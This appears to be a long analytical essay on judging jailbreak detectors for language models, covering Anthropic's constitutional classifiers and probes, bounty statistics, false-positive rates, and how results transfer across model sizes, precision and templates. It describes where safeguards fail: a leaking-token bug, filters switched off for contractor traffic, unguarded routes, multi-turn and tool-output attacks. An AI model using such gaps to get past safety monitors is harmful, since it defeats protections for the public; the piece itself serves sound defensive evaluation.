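### Describing the attacker

A report on red-teaming has to describe the attacker, because an unbroken detector may have faced a student for an afternoon or a team of experts for a year. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker may have the whole model, including its activations and gradients, may see the scores it gives to possible outputs, or may see only the final text. For a detector, the report should also specify whether the attacker can see the detector's score and can tell its blocks from the model's own refusals.

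The report should also state what the attacker knew. Security researchers normally assume that attackers know how a defence works, because its design can leak. Anthropic's comparison of low-compute monitors, however, used prompts from attackers who didn't know about the probes.

Red-teaming effort is hard to measure. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the 2025 paper on Anthropic's first system of this kind, Sharma, Tong and colleagues report more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming. They estimated the hours from usage logs and adjusted them using participants' own reports. The average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the reported figure is near the bottom of the range. Attempts can be counted more exactly, but the effort behind each one can range from planning a conversation carefully to changing one word in a prompt.

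Researchers also disagree about whether an attacker's effort should matter. Nasr's group give their attackers plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that it probably couldn't prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. That aim is reasonable, but hours of red-teaming can't show that Anthropic has met it, because it also depends on how quickly someone notices an attack. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had given less priority to monitoring past traffic for jailbreaks, which it hadn't found useful enough to act on. With Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find new attacks.

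The reward affects who takes part, since someone who could earn more by selling a jailbreak elsewhere has little reason to join. Anthropic's maximum payment rose from $15,000 in the 2025 study to $45,000 by February 2026. By then, its standing programme had averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. Participants must sign a confidentiality agreement and may use the free access only to seek answers to eight harmful questions about biology.

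Finally, the report has to define what counts as a successful attack. Anthropic is mainly looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. It reasons that making a biological weapon takes months, so a non-expert would need help with dozens of questions. It acknowledges that someone might instead get a useful plan from a single session, and it is less confident about its safeguards in that case. A developer worried about single answers would need to count every harmful answer that gets through, and the safeguards could then look much less successful in the same red-teaming.

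### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma's group invited 405 people to attack a version of Claude guarded by two text classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. The participants had to find a universal jailbreak, in this case a method that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's. When the group required a level of detail similar to the unrestricted model's, nobody got answers to more than six. The participants still extracted some harmful information, so the result applies only to universal jailbreaks.

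One submission seemed to be a complete success, but the group traced it to a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens to the user after the classifier had flagged an answer. A test of the classifier's scores alone would have missed this, because the classifier had flagged the answer correctly. While developing the next generation, Cunningham and colleagues also found software bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

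The red-teamers spent 3,000 hours attacking a prototype that refused far more often than later versions. The 0.38-point rise in refusals that Anthropic published comes from a later pair of classifiers, which Sharma's group trained to block information about chemical weapons and tested automatically. In those tests, the guarded system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds held out from training, compared with 14% for the model alone. No single system both withstood the 3,000 hours of attack and added only 0.38 points to the refusal rate.

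*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's 2026 summary of the later work, reports that people found one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers. This was presumably a different bounty from the one in the paper.

### Adding a probe

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026 and presented at ICLR, describes a system with a linear probe as its first stage. The probe reads the activations of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as it writes. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores:

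z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier.

Each z is a score before the sigmoid. If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With an illustrative refusal threshold of 0, the answer would continue, even though the probe alone would have stopped it.

An earlier version used a small text classifier as its first stage. This classifier needed about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. If checking all traffic with the second-stage classifier takes 1 unit of compute, the earlier version took about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe takes almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so the total is about 0.055 units. This is about an eighth as much, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

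Before the red-teaming, the group ran the comparison described earlier, testing probes and text classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges with thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. They excluded every red-teamer whose exchanges were in the training data, so training on a particular person's style could not improve the classifiers' results. The exchanges are still a fixed suite, because nobody adapted them to the new detectors. The group also cut the conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so the results don't cover longer ones.

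In red-teaming of the final system, participants tried to get the guarded model to answer eight questions, for a bounty of up to $35,000. The group graded answers with the rubric method described earlier and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions.

The participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions, so this one must have worked on six or seven.

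These figures work out to about 114 attempts an hour. Red-teamers probably automated many of them or sent small variations in quick succession, so the 198,000 attempts were probably not all separate ideas.

### One finding in 198,000 attempts

Cunningham's group use the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts as their main measure of robustness. By this measure, the final system was the best of the four they tested. The table's last column gives 95% intervals calculated from their counts with a Poisson model, which describes chance variation in the number of rare, independent events.

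| System | Guarded model | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 1,000 attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 |
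| Probe, then text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 |

The newest system's rate is about 73% lower than the oldest system's, but the intervals overlap a lot. This doesn't rule out a real difference. Red-teamers found 14 high-risk vulnerabilities in the two systems combined, and 22% of their attempts were against the newest. If both systems were equally hard to break, we would expect about three of the 14 vulnerabilities to come from the newest, and chance alone would produce one or none about 15% of the time. The results suggest that the newest system is harder to break, but they're far from conclusive.

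The comparison is even weaker because the test changed. Before testing the last two systems, the group replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers sample questions with rubrics, raised the reward for universal jailbreaks, and cut it for narrower ones. They also stopped charging attempts against participants' credits. Free attempts may encourage people to send more prompts per idea, which would lower the rate even if the detector hadn't improved. Clearer instructions may raise it.

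The last two systems both faced the revised test, so comparing them is fairer. They had six findings between them, and the final system received 26% of the attempts. If they were equally robust, the final system would have one finding or none about half the time, so the red-teaming provides almost no evidence that adding the probe made the system harder to break. The results are consistent with the probe making the system much cheaper to run without weakening it, though the interval is too wide to rule out some loss of robustness.

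These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but the attempts are related. A red-teamer may make thousands of attempts to refine one idea, and a successful idea can lead to several related findings. If two people were responsible for most of the 13 findings in the older system, the real uncertainty is much larger than the table shows. Reporting the number of participants and how many findings each made would help readers judge this.

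The group counted attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. This filter is sensible, but it makes the number of attempts depend on the detector. A stricter detector puts more users above 5%, which adds their attempts to the total and can lower the detector's vulnerability rate.

Discovery times are also hard to compare. The final system took 30 hours to break, the longest minimum discovery time among the four, but that figure comes from a single finding. The fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally difficult to attack. Cunningham's group prefer the rate per thousand attempts because measures like discovery time depend heavily on how much red-teaming a system receives.

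Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours doesn't show that one can't be found. Even if each hour gave an independent chance of success, the result would be compatible with a true rate of one universal jailbreak every 580 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work by one person.

A well-equipped team may be able to break a system even when a bounty programme has produced no winner. In the bounty on the version with two text classifiers, no attack produced answers to all the questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. But Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't report whether such experts attacked the final system. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* also describes a universal jailbreak that government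 testers found, which led the company to redesign its safeguards.

### From flags to false positives

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, recording the system's decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries, so the second classifier cleared more than 99% of what the probe sent it.

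A shadow deployment lets a developer measure how often the detector would flag ordinary traffic before any user gets a refusal. But because the system doesn't act on its flags, the developer can't see whether people would reword their requests, complain or give up. Attackers get no feedback either, so a month of uneventful traffic is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch someone trying to evade it.

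The flag rate also differs from the false-positive rate, because some flagged queries may be real attacks. Suppose a million queries include 100 attacks, and the detector flags 500 queries, 80 of which are attacks. The other 420 flags are false, so the false-positive rate is about 0.042%. If none of the million queries is an attack, all 500 flags are false and the rate is 0.05%. When attacks are rare, the flag rate is effectively an upper limit on the false-positive rate, so it is useful even before anyone has reviewed the flags. But Anthropic's summary describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would be accurate only if every flag were false.

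Reading a random sample of flagged queries would give a better estimate. If reviewers read 200 and judged 20 to be real attacks, about 10% of the flags would be correct, with a 95% interval from 6% to 15%. Reviewers can't tell from the flags alone how many attacks the detector missed. They could look for some of them among the roughly 54,500 queries per million that the probe escalates and the second stage clears. That group would not include attacks with low probe scores, so finding those would take another method, such as having a different model search the unflagged traffic.

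### Two refusal rates for the older classifiers

Anthropic has published two different figures for the older generation's refusals on live traffic. Sharma's group report a rise of 0.38 percentage points on Claude.ai traffic, while Cunningham and colleagues report that their own implementation of the older design refused 0.073% of queries. The apparent progress depends heavily on which figure is used as the baseline. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as 87%, which is the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%. Measured from 0.073%, the reduction is only 32%.

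A likely reason for the gap is that the larger figure is per conversation and the smaller one is per query. If each query has an independent 0.073% probability of being refused, a conversation with five queries has about a 0.37% probability of at least one refusal. The two studies also used different classifiers, trained for different sets of weapons. Chance can't explain the gap, because the rise of 0.38 points means about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations behind the larger figure, while a rate of 0.073% would give about four.

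The 0.073% figure is the better comparison because it comes from the same paper and uses the same unit. That paper also gives refusal rates of 0.038% for the single exchange classifier and 0.036% for the two text classifiers in sequence. The final system, at 0.05%, refused a larger share of queries than either. The periods and guarded models differed, so this doesn't prove that the probe caused more refusals, but the published rates don't fall steadily.

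### Blocked requests in Claude Fable 5

Newer figures from Anthropic concern Claude Fable 5, which it launched with classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Flagged requests go to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. Anthropic describes these classifiers as separate AI systems, so we may learn little about probes from the results. But they show how much a live system's flag rate depends on what the developer decides to block.

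At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. We can't compare this directly with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many requests and these classifiers cover many more subjects. Anthropic also set the classifiers to block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. For biology, this meant blocking almost everything. A classifier could therefore work exactly as intended and still keep many legitimate users from getting the model they had asked for.

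Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Without the starting rate, we can't tell how many legitimate requests the new classifier still blocks. A fall from 4% of sessions to 0.6% and a fall from 0.4% to 0.06% would both be 85% reductions. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no detection rate. Before retraining the classifier, the company also rewrote the rules to allow more harmless uses, which accounts for part of the reduction.

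Outside testers measured the effect of safeguards on GPQA Diamond, a set of harmless science exam questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when its safeguards intervened. Few users ask questions like these, so this drop is compatible with safeguards that trigger in fewer than 5% of all sessions.

Future tests may also have to consider who sends a prompt. Anthropic says on its help page for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that its work to block fewer legitimate requests includes using signals of how trustworthy an account is. If two users can get different decisions on the same prompt, researchers who test with new accounts may measure a higher false-refusal rate than established customers experience.

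### What happened when outsiders tested Fable 5

At the launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic said that an outside bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Another outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks. The institute's few days of expert work may be more informative than this last test, which used a fixed suite.

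Three days later, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to the model after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that governments, private organisations and its own staff had by then spent thousands of hours on red-teaming without finding a universal jailbreak. The Amazon technique was narrow, so it does not contradict this claim.

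Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms on routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for them. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The 99% figure describes a technique that Anthropic already knew about and had trained against, so it doesn't show how long someone would need to find a different one.

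Anthropic also argued that the Amazon finding was minor. The technique had led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models, including some from other companies, and found that they could do the same. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a separate claim, made soon after the launch, which Anthropic also rejected, saying it was not a real jailbreak.

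To make such disputes easier to settle, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with other companies. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. These scores produce a rating from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is rated 0, whatever its other scores.

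Severity ratings help developers decide which problems to fix first, but they are a poor substitute for counting a detector's failures. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every scanner can detect it. The same detector failure can also become less severe as other models improve, so a red-teaming report should give the number of bypasses as well as their severity. It would also help if someone other than the developer assigned the ratings.

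### Requests that the detector never sees

A red-team result applies only to traffic that passes through the detector. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging, so there were no flags to review.

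Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message people had sent during that period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. Sonnet 5 may have missed some harmful exchanges, but searching unflagged traffic this way can reveal attacks that don't show up in a flag rate.

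Some gaps in classifier coverage are deliberate. In February 2026, Anthropic allowed one life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its classifiers, and a few hundred other users had exemptions. It also offers a version without classifiers on classified US government networks. These users had been vetted, and some legitimate research would be difficult without such access, but a report on the whole system's protection has to include the gaps.

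If a share u of attacks takes an unguarded route, the overall attack success rate is

u·a₀ + (1 − u)·a₁,

where a₀ is the success rate without the detector and a₁ is the rate with it. Suppose these are 80% and 1%, and 5% of attacks take the unguarded route. The overall rate is 4% + 0.95%, or about 5%, and four-fifths of the successful attacks never meet the detector. Improving the detector until a₁ is zero would lower the overall rate only to 4%. An adaptive attacker who knows about the unguarded route, and can get access to it, will use it every time.

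## Why do results on small local models not support deployment claims?

A developer cannot train a probe on a small model and use it on a larger one, because the probe's weights fit only the activations of the model it was trained on. Llama-3.1-8B represents each token with a vector of 4,096 numbers and Llama-3.3-70B uses 8,192, so the small model's probe has too few weights for the large one. Even when two models use vectors of the same length, a given position in the vector means something different in each.

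A developer moving a detector from one model to another can reuse only the method, which includes the labelled prompts, the procedure for choosing a layer and the way of combining token scores. The developer has to train a new probe, set a new threshold and repeat the tests. When McKenzie and colleagues applied their method to two smaller models, they searched for the best layer again in each one. Results from one model are only a rough guide to the next, because the same method can perform very differently even on models of the same size.

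### Same size, different results

Tehabsim and colleagues ran the same detectors on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With the false-positive limit set at 5%, one detector, MTK, caught 0.2% of one family of suffix attacks on Llama-3 and 100% on Mistral. The Mistral result depended heavily on the random seed, and the median over 50 seeds was 30%. MTK also caught 3% of the Zulu translations on Llama-2, 11% on Vicuna, 69% on Mistral and 75% on Llama-3.

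HiddenDetect's average AUROC ranged from 0.59 on Llama-3, not much better than guessing, to 0.93 on Vicuna. The test used an adapted version that read layers 16 to 29 in every model, so choosing layers separately for each model might have narrowed the gap.

Even the ranking of the detectors changed. The table shows the average detection rate over the twelve attack families at a 1% budget.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
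|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
| MTK | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 8.5% |

The linear probe did best on three models, but on Vicuna it did worse than the three other detectors that use internal signals. A researcher who tested only Vicuna would recommend MTK, even though the probe did better on the other three models. MTK's lead on Vicuna may come partly from a looser threshold, since it flagged 2.0% of harmless prompts and the probe flagged 1.2%. But HiddenDetect also beat the probe on Vicuna while flagging only 0.6%.

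Size can't explain these differences. Llama-2's chat model and this version of Vicuna even started from the same base model, and differ mainly in how their developers trained them for conversation.

### Do probes work better on larger models?

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), the most thorough study of model size, suggests that probes work better on larger models. Wu and Wei trained the same two kinds of probe on 20 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built datasets for six tasks, including recognising false statements, harmful requests and jailbreaks. Each example is paired with another that differs only in the words that decide the label. In the jailbreak dataset, a harmful request and its harmless counterpart use the same jailbreak template, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the template.

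Wu and Wei measured a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. With plenty of labelled examples, the error fell as models grew, on all six tasks and in all five model families. It roughly followed

E(N) = A·N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. For a probe that reads every layer, trained to recognise false statements in Qwen2.5 models, A was 0.15 and α was 0.22. Each doubling of model size therefore cut the error by about 14%. The measured error was 0.18 on the smallest model and 0.056 on the largest.

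Larger models also needed fewer labels. With D labels, the error was approximately

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N))·B / (B + D·√N),

with B about 3,400 for the same probe and task. The error starts at 0.5, which is guessing, and falls towards E(N) as labels are added. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.68 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.82 for one with 72 billion. With a million labels, it gives about 0.90 and 0.94. A test on a small model may therefore understate how well the same method would rank prompts on a larger one, especially when labels are scarce.

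How much the error falls as models get larger depends on the model family. On the same task, doubling the model's size multiplied the error by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family and by 0.93 in Ministral-3. At those rates, a model ten times larger would have about 60% less error in Qwen3.5 and 21% less in Ministral-3. A developer can't predict this rate from a result on one small model.

Results from several sizes in the same model family are more useful. After fitting their formulas to at least three smaller models, Wu and Wei predicted the error on the next size to within 0.02 in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. This is accurate enough to help plan a probe, but an error of 0.02 in AUROC can greatly change the detection rate. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 would catch about 41% of attacks at a false-positive rate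 of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.97 would catch about 63%.

Wu and Wei fitted their formulas to base models, but most of the 20 models' commercial counterparts have been trained further as chat assistants. This difference may not matter much. Wu and Wei also tested the chat versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models on false statements, and the error was lower than for the base model at every size. For two newer Qwen chat models, the error was about 0.005 above the trend for base models.

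McKenzie's group found a similar pattern in a smaller comparison, using probes trained to recognise high-stakes conversations rather than jailbreaks. The probes' average AUROC was 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B. The models come from two families, so size may not account for the whole difference.

### Larger models and unfamiliar data

Larger models can lose their advantage when the test prompts come from new datasets. Wang and colleagues also used one probe method on models of several sizes. The table covers the probes whose harmful training examples came from BeaverTailsEval, and shows how many requests they detected in two harmful datasets not used for training.

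| Model | HarmBench detected | AdvBench detected |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3, 4B | 29.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma-3, 27B | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1, 70B | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 21.0% | 36.2% |

On Gemma and Llama, the larger model's probe detected roughly half as many requests as the smaller model's. On Qwen, the middle-sized model's probe detected the most. When the harmful training examples came from ForbiddenQuestions, the probes on the larger Gemma and Llama models again detected fewer requests, while detection on Qwen rose slightly with size but never exceeded 7%.

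These results don't contradict Wu and Wei's, because the tests used different kinds of data. Wu and Wei made their training and test examples by the same procedure, and the twins left probes few superficial differences to rely on. Wang's group trained on sources that a simple word counter could nearly always tell apart, then tested on other sources. A larger model's activations may make harm easier to detect, but a probe trained on data like Wang's can still learn to detect something other than harm.

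The two studies also measure different quantities. Wang's group counted the prompts on the correct side of a fixed threshold, while Wu and Wei's main results use AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks prompts without fixing a threshold. Because a detector can rank prompts well and still miss most attacks at its threshold, Wang's results don't prove that larger models' activations contain less information about harm. But if a developer installs the detector with its threshold unchanged, it will still miss harmful requests.

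The evidence suggests that detectors tend to work better on larger models when the training data are good and the new prompts resemble those data. On unfamiliar prompts, a small model's result could be higher or lower than the larger model's, and a developer has to test the larger model to find out which.

### How easily the undefended model gives harmful answers

A local model may be easier or harder to jailbreak than the deployed one. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that an attacker of fixed ability succeeds less often against more capable models, although four early Llama models resisted attacks better than their abilities would predict. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025), however, found that one attack succeeded more often on the larger models in several families, by about 8 to 12 percentage points on average across three sets of requests.

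How much a detector reduces attack success depends on how often attacks work without it. Suppose a detector blocks 70% of the attacks that would otherwise work on each model. If half of all attack prompts work on the local model and 2% work on the deployed one, the detector lowers attack success by 35 percentage points locally but by only 1.4 points in deployment. Local results therefore overstate the absolute reduction when the local model is easier to jailbreak than the deployed one, and understate it when it is harder.

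The 70% figure might not hold for other models either, since different attacks work on different models. It could rise or fall, and measuring the change on a well-defended model takes many more prompts. To collect 200 working attacks, a researcher needs about 400 prompts if half of them work, but about 10,000 if only 2% do.

### How useful the harmful answers are

Small models often give answers that a judge counts as harmful but nobody could use. Tehabsim's group found this when they checked 40 answers by hand. More capable models know more, and Zhu and colleagues found that these models also lose less of their ability when jailbroken.

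A local test therefore tends to understate the harm from each missed attack. Suppose 10% of attacks on a local model still get answers judged harmful, and 7.5% of those answers are usable, as in the hand check. The attacker then gets usable help from 0.75% of attacks. If a deployed model gives harmful answers to 1% of attacks, but 80% of those answers are usable, the attacker gets usable help from 0.8% of attacks, which is about the same even though the attack success rate is a tenth as high.

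Grading whether the answers are usable would correct part of this bias on the local model, but it wouldn't show what a more capable model would write in response to the same attack.

### Reduced numerical precision

Many people quantise local models, storing each weight in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16. This lets the model run on cheaper hardware but slightly changes its activations and answers. Commercial services may also use reduced precision, so either the local model or the deployed one could be the less precise.

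Small changes in precision seem to matter little for a detector that reads only the prompt. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three open models, then varied the number format (16 or 32 bits) and the batch size (how many inputs the hardware processes together). Only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts changed between runs on the same prompt. Changes in each direction were about equally common, so the probes did not become consistently stricter or more lenient.

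Verdicts changed more often when the probes read the model's answer. With one 16-bit format, changing only the batch size made the model generate a different token (a word or word fragment) within the first 20 in a quarter of cases. Where the text differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where it matched. The probes were mostly responding to different text rather than to rounding errors. Khatri tested probes for sentiment and spam, so the rates for jailbreak detectors could differ.

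A number format can also make activations unusable. In the other 16-bit format, Gemma-3-4B's activations exceeded the largest number the format can hold, so a probe had no usable data from the middle and later layers.

More aggressive quantisation can change a model's behaviour. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) studied models that had picked up a preference for pandas from seemingly unrelated training data, such as sequences of numbers. At 16 bits, the probability of a panda answer was about 55%. One method of quantisation to 4 bits raised this to 64%, while models without the preference stayed near 17%. The paper concludes that safety tests must use the exact quantised weights the developer plans to deploy.

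*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) found that some quantised models kept an acceptable score for general quality but became noticeably worse at refusing harmful requests. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, confirmed all ten cases. The study also tried four probes of the models' internal states, and none could separate these cases from the others. Detecting a jailbreak in a prompt is a different task, but this result is a reason not to assume that probes will reveal the effects of quantisation.

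Rounding can also remove information from the activations. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) rounded the stored activations of Llama-3.1-8B's chat model for a sample of prompts. Every prompt still had distinct activations at 8 bits, but at 4 bits some different prompts had identical activations, mostly in the deeper layers. No detector could distinguish those prompts using only those activations. The model itself ran at full precision, so this did not test quantised weights.

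None of these studies measured how quantised weights affect a jailbreak detector's detection rate, so we don't know whether a local test on a 4-bit model overstates or understates that rate.

### Templates and system prompts

A chat model receives a user's message inside a chat template, which adds markers that separate the speakers. A system prompt may also give instructions before the conversation begins. Researchers sometimes leave these out. Khatri, for example, gave the models plain text without a template.

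A system prompt can change the activations for everything that follows it. No result here shows whether this helps or hurts detection, but David and Fomin found that the effect of text added after the user's message could vary greatly between models. On Gemma-4-12B, adding an instruction to classify the message raised the AUROC on sources held out of training from 0.74 to 0.93. Without that instruction, the AUROC was already 0.93 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 on Qwen3.5-9B.

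The best wording also depended on the probe, even among probes that combine scores from many tokens. For those probes, 110 of 120 combinations of probe and added text did better than the same probe with no added text. A developer should therefore train the probe, set its threshold and test it using the service's real template and system prompt. Changing the system prompt later is a reason to test the detector again.

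### Documents, conversations and tools

Most local tests use short, single messages, which usually makes a detector look better than it would in a service that accepts long documents. On long documents, a detector can miss more attacks if it averages token scores, and raise more false alarms if it takes the maximum.

Conversations add another difficulty because attackers can spread a request over several messages. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected at Google missed a far larger share of these attacks than of known single-message jailbreaks. The two sets of attacks also differed in other ways, but the gap shows that a low miss rate on single messages is weak evidence of a low miss rate on conversations.

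An AI agent also reads emails, web pages and the results of other programs, any of which can contain hostile instructions. Wu and Wei placed harmful requests and their harmless counterparts inside the same 65 tool outputs, emails and web pages, and the error again fell as model size increased. But in one unfamiliar collection of tool results, Fomin's probe caught fewer attacks on a 70-billion-parameter model than on an 8-billion-parameter one. We can't predict a detector's performance on an agent from a chat test, which will probably overstate it if the detector was never trained on tool results.

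### Real users and real attackers

Tehabsim's tests showed that thresholds set on curated harmless prompts usually make a detector look better than it would be with real users. HiddenDetect on Mistral was an exception. Its threshold was set to flag up to 5% of harmless prompts, but it flagged only 2.6% of those in ToxicChat. No standard adjustment can correct for this, because the size and direction of the error depend on the detector, the model and the traffic.

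A local test can underestimate or overestimate how well a detector would work in deployment, depending on how the attacker uses their access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can inspect its activations and gradients, and can make unlimited attempts without risking an account ban. A test against a skilled attacker with this access is probably harder on the detector than most attacks on a commercial service. But Tehabsim's group, like many others, used only published prompts, which makes the test easier than a determined attack.

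If a service runs an open model, attackers can download the same weights and practise attacks in private, so the developer should test against an attacker with full access to the model. The detector protects only the hosted service, since people who run their own copy can leave it out.

### What small models are good for

Small and open models make many useful experiments possible. Khatri ran most of the experiments on a single graphics processor rented through Google Colab, then retrained and retested all the probes and got exactly the same accuracy each time. McKenzie's whole project, including failed experiments, used about $7,000 of computing, even though its main model had 70 billion parameters. Outsiders could not repeat this kind of work on Claude or Gemini because those models' activations are not public.

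Researchers find faults by repeating work. Tehabsim's group could run MTK with 50 seeds and find formatting errors in its reference bank because MTK's code and the models were open. Such faults are worth checking for in any system that uses the method. Success on one model is little evidence that a detector will work on the next, though one clear failure is enough to disprove a claim that it works on every model.

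Small models can also help developers choose a design. Wu and Wei used Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters to predict which of two probes would do better on the 32-billion-parameter version. They predicted that the simpler probe would have less error with fewer than about 9,300 labels, and the larger probe with more. The measured crossover was about 9,100. Across many such choices, their predictions identified the better probe, or one almost as good, 82% of the time.

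Some designs from open research have reached commercial systems. McKenzie's group used a probe that averages scores over short windows and takes the highest average. Kramár's group combined this idea with learned weights for each token in the probe they selected, and their findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues built on published work on linear probes when they designed Anthropic's system. Both companies trained new probes on their own models and ran new tests.

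### Three claims of different strength

A local test can support the most modest claim, which is that a particular detector works on one model and one dataset. To support that claim, researchers need to identify the exact model, precision and template, say where the threshold came from, and report false positives on new harmless prompts and the detection rate for each attack family. If the detector depends on a random choice of examples, they should also repeat the test with different choices.

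To support the broader claim that the method works across models, researchers have to apply the same procedure to several model families and sizes, retrain the detector for each model, and test it on datasets and attack families not used for training. They should report every model's result, because an average could hide a failure like the linear probe's on Vicuna.

A method that meets its target on all four tested models could still fail on about half of all models. If it worked on only 47% of models, it would still succeed on four randomly chosen ones about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). By the same calculation, a method that succeeds on 20 out of 20 models could still fail on about 14% of all models. The real uncertainty is greater, because researchers usually choose models that are popular and easy to run, and models in one family resemble each other.

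The most ambitious claim is that a system in use prevents harmful answers without refusing too many legitimate requests. Supporting it requires testing the complete system, including the detector, the model's own refusals and the software that stops an answer. The developer needs to measure how often the detector flags live traffic, for example in a shadow deployment, and let attackers adapt to what the system blocks. People or a well-checked judge must also decide whether the answers that get through are useful.

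Cunningham's group collected most of this evidence for a system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their central claim concerns only universal jailbreaks. It doesn't cover other subjects or a later model, which would need a new probe and new tests.

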